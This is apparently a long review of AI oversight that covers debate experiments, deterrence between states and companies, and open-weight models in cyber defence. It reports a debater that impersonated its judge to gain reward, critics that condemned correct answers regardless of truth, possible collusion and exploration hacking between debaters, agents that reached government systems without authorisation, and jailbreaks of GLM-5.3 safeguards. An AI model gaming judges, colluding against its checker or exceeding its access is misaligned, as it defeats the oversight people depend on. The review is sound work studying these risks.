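*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. One AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, though one of these gains fell to 7 with a simpler prompt. Debate made no clear difference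 in the other two pairings. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

So debaters need to know more than the judge as well as be evenly matched with each other, because a critic who knows no more than the judge can add little. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the more capable models. Letting the two sides answer each other's arguments made no measurable difference, which suggests most of the benefit came from having a second opinion.

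People may benefit from debate more than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Some of the improvement may have come from people giving up a false belief and guessing, which would have brought them to 50%. But when the researchers combined people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is harder to explain by guessing.

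Among AI judges with no prompted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Letting AI judges discuss a debate had mixed effects. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the corresponding figures were 19% and 26%. Independence among the judges may therefore matter even when the debaters are copies.

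Not every study finds the same result for AI judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and found that it raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. With debate, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Some of the good results with human judges may not last. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier research on simple methods of oversight and finds that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Judges' systematic mistakes are a more lasting danger, because debaters can learn to exploit them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies these mistakes as a weak point of debate.

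Some evidence supports the claim that lying is harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) asked models which side they preferred before assigning positions, and found that they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The questions were matters of opinion, though, so the finding is about sincerity rather than truth, and a sincere debater can still be wrong.

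### Training the debaters against each other

Debate is meant to be a way of training AIs, but most of the experiments above only asked existing models to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to solve mathematical problems as Alice and to criticise the solutions as Bob. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts that favoured her, and Bob's was the remaining share.

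Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on questions without known answers.

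This worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticisms. Even though one model played both roles, Bob had an advantage in early trials without a limit. He won on almost every problem by writing at great length, which the judge found convincing.

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment in which the critic also had the last word. Alice's solutions improved, but Bob learned to condemn them whether or not they were right. In the longer version, he agreed with Alice at first and then attacked her in his final speech, when she could no longer answer. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

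Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* comes closest to testing unequal debaters. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could then strengthen either side separately by selecting the statements that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic fixed this, but choosing the strongest of ten criticisms was hardly better than using an ordinary one.

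That suggests an ordinary critic is enough, but in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The most likely explanation is that Alice could learn a fixed critic's weaknesses over a long training run, whereas Arcadia Alignment only selected from existing solutions. If that's right, an even match matters most when the debaters have time to adapt to each other. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 problems in its main experiment, and its results can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

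### Would the debaters collude?

Copies of the same model are easy to match evenly but hard to make independent, because they would share any hidden goal. If both copies wanted people to approve a dangerous plan, one could propose it and the other could raise a weak objection and lose on purpose. Even some people who accept Drexler's argument about collusion in large, varied groups of AIs expect two highly capable debaters to collude.

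Irving and colleagues point out that repeating a zero-sum game gives the players no reason to cooperate, because one player's total gain is still the other's loss. That reasoning covers only the game's points, not other goals the debaters might share. Irving and colleagues also warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, since the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They acknowledge that a strong AI might hack the system so that both sides won forever. One debater could win by exposing the other's attempt, as long as it still wanted to win in the ordinary way.

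A better reply is that training should break up collusion. If Bob usually stays silent about Alice's lies but occasionally exposes one, he gets a higher reward when he does, and training makes him do it more often. Collusion would survive only if he almost never tried to expose her. A model that understood its training might deliberately avoid trying, which researchers call exploration hacking. As *Can we trust the judge* explains, Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers guard against this by training Bob to find flaws while keeping Alice fixed, but that training can reward only the objections Bob actually makes.

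Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of collusion. They told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to persuade a weakened judge that wrong answers were right and right answers wrong. At first Alice obeyed, but she sometimes revealed that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. After training, she ignored the instruction and was about as accurate as in an ordinary debate. Bob kept inventing errors in her work, and the judge often believed him. The experiment shows that rewards can override an instruction in a prompt. A goal acquired earlier in training might be much harder to remove. A model with such a goal could also behave well in debates and pursue the goal later, when answering questions without an opponent.

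A debater from another company would be less likely to share a hidden goal with its opponent. But if one company's AI were far ahead, the other company's debater, like any outside checker, might be too weak to catch its best lies. The training experiments of 2026 used one model for both debaters, so they don't show how well debate between two different models would work.

Debate also depends on the people who run it. They choose the questions, the rules and the judge, and training rewards whatever persuades that judge. A company that picked a judge sympathetic to its own interests would train an AI to defend those interests well. Even a perfectly honest debate would only show the company's managers that a plan was dangerous, and neither debater could stop them from going ahead anyway.

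## Can rival companies and states hold one another in check?

According to the balance-of-power argument, rivals can have the power to make a company's managers drop a dangerous plan. States that fear domination by a stronger one tend to arm themselves or form alliances against it. Rival companies and governments might restrain a reckless AI developer in the same way.

James Madison applied the idea to the branches of a single government in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay in favour of ratifying the US Constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He argued that the members of each branch should have the constitutional means and personal motives to resist encroachments by the others. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers, and he suggested that the executive might need strengthening. His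 balance therefore depends on a constitution that weakens the strongest party in advance. A government could do this to the AI companies in its own country, but nobody has that kind of authority over governments.

Rivals also have to notice an encroachment in time to resist it. That is easy when a president openly defies Congress, but it may be very hard when a company or a state is training an AI in private.

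### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for a balance between states is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wrote the paper, think powerful states will sabotage any rival's project that threatens to dominate them, and that governments should turn this tendency into a stable system of deterrence.

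States would start by watching each other's chips, data centres and leading scientists. They would look mainly for what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research with no human involvement, because this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A state that saw a rival attempting it would respond with increasingly severe attacks. It might begin by secretly corrupting the rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI.

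*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states could already sabotage their rivals' AI projects. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Most labs' security is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state that expected its rivals to wreck its project before completion would gain little by starting one.

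This argument doesn't require states to have equally good AI. The weaker state only needs to be able to find and damage the stronger state's project. Russia might have more reason than China to attack an American project, because Russia has less hope of catching up.

### Why nuclear deterrence can survive a large gap

Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Suppose a weak state has 200 nuclear warheads and a strong one has several thousand. If the strong state had a 99% chance of destroying each of the weak state's warheads, independently of the others, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying all 200. A single surviving warhead could destroy a city, so even a huge advantage in numbers doesn't make an attack safe. The strong state would need near-perfect methods of attack or defence. With a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead,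 its chance of destroying them all would rise to 82%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If D is 100 and I is negligible, the prize must be worth more than 11 when π is 90%, but more than 900 when π is 10%. The paper finds no such protection in an AI race. A follower that waits will have no way to retaliate once the leader's AI works, and if the leader loses control of its AI, both sides suffer.

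That assumes superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon. States can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If so, a nuclear-armed state could remain fairly safe despite falling far behind in AI. But it would have less reason to sabotage its rival's AI project, and its threats to risk war over that project would be less believable.

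In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose strengthening this kind of protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whichever side is ahead. If this worked, a rival's lead would be less frightening, so neither side would need to attack as early.

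Hendrycks and Khoja consider comparisons with nuclear retaliation unhelpful because MAIM is pre-emptive. They liken it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it. They want MAIM to keep the peace only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. But sabotage has to happen before the rival's AI is strong enough to protect itself, whereas a submarine can launch its missiles even after its country has lost a war.

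### Would rivals notice in time?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and easy to see coming, while progress in AI is neither. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that counting chips and data centres reveals little about better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers and developers with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American equivalents. Spies would have to watch many labs at once, and might steal the labs' secrets instead of only monitoring them.

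A state could also mistake ordinary business for a bid for dominance. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence agencies. If there were a 2% chance in a given month that a rival was making a real bid, and spies detected 90% of real bids but also raised the alarm in 10% of normal months, only about 16% of alarms would be real. A government that knew this might still strike if it thought domination would be more than 6.4 times as bad as the conflict a strike would cause. If inspections reduced false alarms to 1% of normal months, about 65% of alarms would be real.

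It is also unclear what should count as crossing the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argues that a ban on fully automated AI research would come too late, because such research might produce a decisive advantage within days or weeks. A state could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack, since models that get better at ordinary programming usually get better at AI research too.

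Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have threatened to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Small attacks could also warn a rival that it had gone too far.

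A threat can deter even if it is vague about how a state will respond, but the state must be able to tell when to respond. An attack on a power grid is obvious to its victims, whereas a state might not know that a rival had automated its research.

### Hardened projects and the risk of war

Sabotage might slow a determined rival without stopping it. MIRI notes that developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier version, and that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have affected. In war games about AI, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, but one author had not seen them halt development. If each attack caused a six-month delay, one attack would cancel a six-month lead, but cancelling a two-year lead would take four attacks. The leader would have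 more time to prepare for each new attack, and more reason to retaliate.

A leader could also protect its project by spreading it across many sites, moving it underground or improving its cyberdefences. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this would be slow and expensive, and would alert other states to the leader's intentions. But a state with better AI could probably make its computers harder to attack well before it could protect its buildings from missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone. Without the milder options on the escalation ladder, the follower would have to choose between doing nothing and risking a major war.

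The leader might doubt that its rival would take that risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader can make its own threats, and that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, with or without their plan, racing to superintelligence would tempt frightened states to attack. This is a good reason to try to manage the conflict, but it doesn't make the threats more credible.

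Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who argue that halting an AI project leaves the leader about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. In that case, the leader may as well continue. The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if being sabotaged would be worse than stopping voluntarily. It might be worse if the leader wasted a fortune on its project or provoked a wider conflict, or if a voluntary halt would have persuaded its rival to stop too.

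Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these personal guesses gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

As one state pulled ahead, its rival would probably lose the ability to detect a bid for dominance before it lost the ability to stop one. The rival could still see the leader's largest data centres from space and hit them with missiles, but it would know less and less about what the AIs inside could do.

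### Why would a state let inspectors in?

Inspections could partly replace spying. An agreement to limit AI development would require verifying how many advanced chips each side had, where they were, and whether they were being used to train new models, do automated research or serve customers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using technology to verify where chips are, and inspecting data centres with help from AI.

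Suppose a country declares 1,000 data centres and secretly uses 10 of them for forbidden research. Inspectors who visited 100 at random would have a 65% chance of visiting at least one of the 10, and 300 visits would raise that to 97%. They would also have to recognise the research when they saw it, and visits to declared sites would never uncover an undeclared one. MIRI would therefore set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. These activities are easier to monitor than an AI's abilities, but limiting them would also delay some of AI's benefits.

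Inspections expose valuable secrets and make cheating harder, so a state has little reason to accept them unless it fears something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this reasoning circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would detect them. Espionage might solve this problem if it revealed enough to make the first threats credible.

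A simple model shows how a leader's motive to agree depends on its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause, and looks for the costs at which pausing is in a state's own interest. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, an equal agreement is worth 50, and losing is worth nothing. There is also some chance that the race ends in a disaster worth nothing to anyone:

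| Chance that the race ends in disaster | Leader prefers an equal agreement if its chance of winning, barring disaster, is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 83% |
| Over 50% | Any chance, even 100% |

In this model, the leader has reason to stop because it might lose to its rival or lose control of its own AI. A growing lead removes only the first risk. A state certain to win would still prefer an equal agreement if it believed the race was more likely than not to end in disaster.

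The leader could also offer an unequal agreement. If the prize were worth 100, the leader had a 90% chance of winning and the chance of disaster was 20%, the leader could expect 72 from racing and the follower 8. Both would do better if they agreed that the leader would get 80 and the follower 20. The follower would have to accept a much worse deal than it could have got earlier, and might have no way to enforce even that one. Goldstein identifies the same problem in bargains between humans and an AI that is growing stronger.

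### What the leader gives up

The United States would have to give up the chance of a decisive victory to stay in the balance. Wildeford and Delaney note that the balance would lock in the present distribution of power, including that of governments that Americans might hope to see become more democratic. In return, the United States would avoid a war that it might lose or that might destroy both sides, and would have more time to make its AI safe. Delaney adds that if both countries survived as major powers, the United States could still achieve most of its aims.

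The leader would also have to remain vulnerable. Delaney lists policies for anyone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race, including building data centres in remote places and not adopting the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the leader is doing. But weak security could help criminals and terrorists steal the same AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from such people, so the two aims are hard to reconcile.

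A leading state that refused to remain vulnerable could try to reassure its rivals instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour, and using hardware that prevents AIs from having certain abilities. Delaney doubts that any promise a state made before becoming dominant could bind it afterwards. AIs might offer some protection if they refused to help overthrow foreign governments or to build successors without the same rule, but rivals would need a way to check that the rule worked.

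### What companies can do to each other

Companies can compete for a rival's customers and staff, lobby for stricter laws, and test whatever the rival sells, but they can't lawfully sabotage its data centre or demand to inspect it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to assist with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

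Rivals have a commercial motive to find each other's faults, and their staff may think of tests that the developer's own staff would not. But when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both took part voluntarily, and the models were already public. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing safety tests. A company that had moved far ahead could keep its best AI for internal use, so that rivals could not test it.

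Outside evaluators have mostly relied on permission too. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release because the developers let them. But outsiders can sometimes find problems without permission. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites belonging to two US government bodies, which OpenAI had not noticed. Transluce could do this without an AI as capable as OpenAI's, presumably because the agents had left traces outside the company. A model with a dangerous goal would leave no such traces if it had never operated outside the company.

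On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to have "robust internal controls" and hire an independent auditor to assess them. A committee of its own board will then evaluate the auditor's reports. Görgen points out that no public authority will receive the reports or be able to impose penalties.

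The accord's measures make each company responsible for policing itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Even an auditor who is independent of the managers may be unable to stop them if the board does nothing. In Madison's terms, the accord gives rivals no new means of resisting one another. According to the accord, turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

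OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a joint standards body, which Görgen says would define how companies report incidents. Shared standards could stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over careful ones. They could also let the companies agree on rules that suited them all, much as an AI might collude with its checker. Görgen is distrustful mainly because OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but didn't tell the government until September 10.

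Among companies, the motive to agree would probably fail first. A leading company needs its rivals' approval while customers see their products as close substitutes, but needs it much less once no rival offers anything similar. Rivals might well detect a problem then but be able only to publicise it.

### Governments as the stronger party

Unlike rival companies, a government has the legal power to make inspections compulsory. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that there is currently no productive and predictable balance between AI companies and the American state. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon punished the company by labelling it a supply-chain risk, while still depending on its AI to support military operations in Iran.

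Segal also notes that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do. Here too, a government might fail to detect a danger that it has the power to stop. It could close a dangerous data centre, but it might have to rely on the owner to tell it about the danger.

Britain has proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", that would address part of this problem. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes Andy Burnham's plan for the compact, which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Under the plan, humans could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage those risks. Burnham also wants AI to benefit the public and to be kept away from bad actors.

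No other country has to accept any of this yet, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the effort needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham's main argument for joining is that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. This would endanger even a country with no serious rivals, so the argument could persuade a leading country that no longer feared being overtaken. But that country might decide to manage the danger alone, and other countries could do little to make it let their experts in.

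## Does wide access to AI let defenders keep pace with attackers?

People who can't inspect or stop a leading AI developer might still protect themselves if they had capable AI of their own. A hospital could use it to find weaknesses in its computers before criminals did, and a rogue AI would face millions of well-equipped defenders instead of a handful of companies.

### The case for spreading AI widely

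In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI and that broad access reduces it. He thinks broad access is also the best way to let defenders secure their own sites. He thinks competition between companies with closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, make one less likely still. He would also like people to use their AIs to check each other's.

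Naam accepts that people will misuse open models, as they have misused every other technology, but he fears the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing his family's stories about it. He says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. Many people who want tight control over AI believe this, so much of their disagreement with Naam is about how dangerous one model could become.

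In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means developing technologies that protect people sooner than technologies that help attackers. Buterin compares island powers, which could be open and democratic, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he says the "d" could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential", and that he objects to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

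Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) applies this objection to a plan in which safety-minded companies would widen their lead over other developers, then use the extra time to make their AI safe before releasing it. He thinks this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate everyone else. He sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, but says he has only medium confidence in all of these views.

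Open-weight models have practical advantages for defenders, who can run them on their own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu and its partners used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to find 2,436 flaws in 269 major software projects. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

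These advantages protect people only if the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers' and defenders use it in time. They also depend on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much money or time attacking takes compared with defending. If one attacker could undo the work of a thousand defenders, giving everyone the same AI would not keep people safe.

### When does more searching help defenders?

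In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides can favour attackers while both are investing little, and defenders once both are investing a lot. At first, defenders have missed most of the weaknesses that attackers find, but with enough investment defenders find and fix nearly everything that an attacker could find.

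Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equally good tools. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender doesn't. If each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the other, the attacker has a 9% chance of being able to use it (0.1 × 0.9). The table shows what happens as both sides improve together:

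| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

An AI that raised both sides from 10% to 50% would make the program less safe, but one that raised them from 50% to 99% would make it much safer. So the same AI could endanger software that nobody has checked carefully and protect software whose owners already find most of the flaws. New code also adds new flaws, so a program that changes quickly might never reach the bottom of the table.

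The example is too pessimistic if both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Shared blind spots make AI checkers less useful, but here the attacker has the same blind spots as the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no flaws left to exploit once the defender had fixed them.

The code library curl is probably among the software with the fewest flaws left to find. It is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly scanned it with several AI tools before they tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Few hospitals or small companies run software that anyone has examined so closely.

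### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and exploited them without human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software, but didn't release the model to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

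In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was such a large advance. It combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests were of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw once an attacker has found it.

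The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Both could help defenders a great deal, because people have to check each report before they change the software.

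On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similarly strong at building exploits. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open-weight models.

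A staged release like this one deliberately limits a capability to a few users for a while. The example of the ten flaws shows the advantage. Suppose that both sides can find 50% of the flaws with existing tools, so an attacker can use 2.5 on average, and that a new model can find 90%. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can find nine flaws while defenders have still fixed only five, which leaves about 4.5 for attackers to use until defenders catch up. If defenders get it first and fix everything it finds, attackers with the old tools can use only 0.5. That rises to 0.9 when attackers get the new model too, still well below the original 2.5.

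A staged release achieves the "defensive" part of Buterin's programme but gives up the "decentralized" part. It also lets one company decide which defenders get access first. The large software companies in Glasswing can fix flaws for billions of users, but a small manufacturer whose code runs a hospital's equipment may have to wait.

### How long does the head start last?

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated how far the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 from March at 157, GPT-5.5 from April at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had already reached 171. GLM-5.3 was a little weaker than Mythos Preview on this measure, although some scores rest on only a few tests.

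In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before open-weight models catch up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the lag has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer released its weights in November, matched a closed model from June in three simulated networks. The lag in general capability seems shorter, at about three months by Raschka's estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

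AISI also points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and no developer can monitor their use or ban them. The low price of open-weight models helps both attackers and defenders. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the head start mattered as much as Anthropic suggested. He wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert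 (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

Both sides find more flaws as their tools improve, so disclosures would rise whether attackers were gaining or losing ground. Successful attacks are better evidence of which side is winning, but victims may not notice or admit to them. If GLM-5.3 did less damage than people feared, one reason may be the months defenders spent fixing flaws before its release.

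### Fixes that arrive too late

A defender who finds a flaw first still has to get the repair to users. Software developers often publish a fix before it reaches everyone, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to steal files from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page with one of these versions.

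Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so better AI would not have helped them prevent this attack. They would have needed to deliver the fixes sooner or hide them until users had updated. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the researchers couldn't repeat the attack on Chrome, though a stronger model might succeed.

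Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, which is true once the systems are in place. But The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who points out that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Hospitals can't easily switch off equipment to update it, and many have nobody to do the work, so giving them a better model closes only part of this gap.

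### Biological attacks

Defenders have a further advantage in software because they can repair it. A person who is vulnerable to a new virus stays vulnerable until there is a vaccine or treatment, and making and distributing one takes far longer than sending out a software update. AI might help people design a vaccine in days, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. Attackers could therefore have the advantage in biology however widely AI spreads. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that the removable guardrails on open-weight models cover biological capabilities as well as hacking.

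The number of potential attackers also matters more here. Suppose 100 million people have a model that could help them make a dangerous virus, and one in a million of them tries. If each of these 100 attempts has a 99% chance of failing, there is still a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Society would have to stop each attempt with 99.99% reliability to lower this to 1%. Most successful cyberattacks harm a limited number of victims, but a single contagious virus could spread across the world.

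Supporters of wide access can reply that knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Governments can require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and can restrict dangerous materials, no matter who has access to AI. Buterin's programme also includes cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks, which work even against diseases that nobody has seen before.

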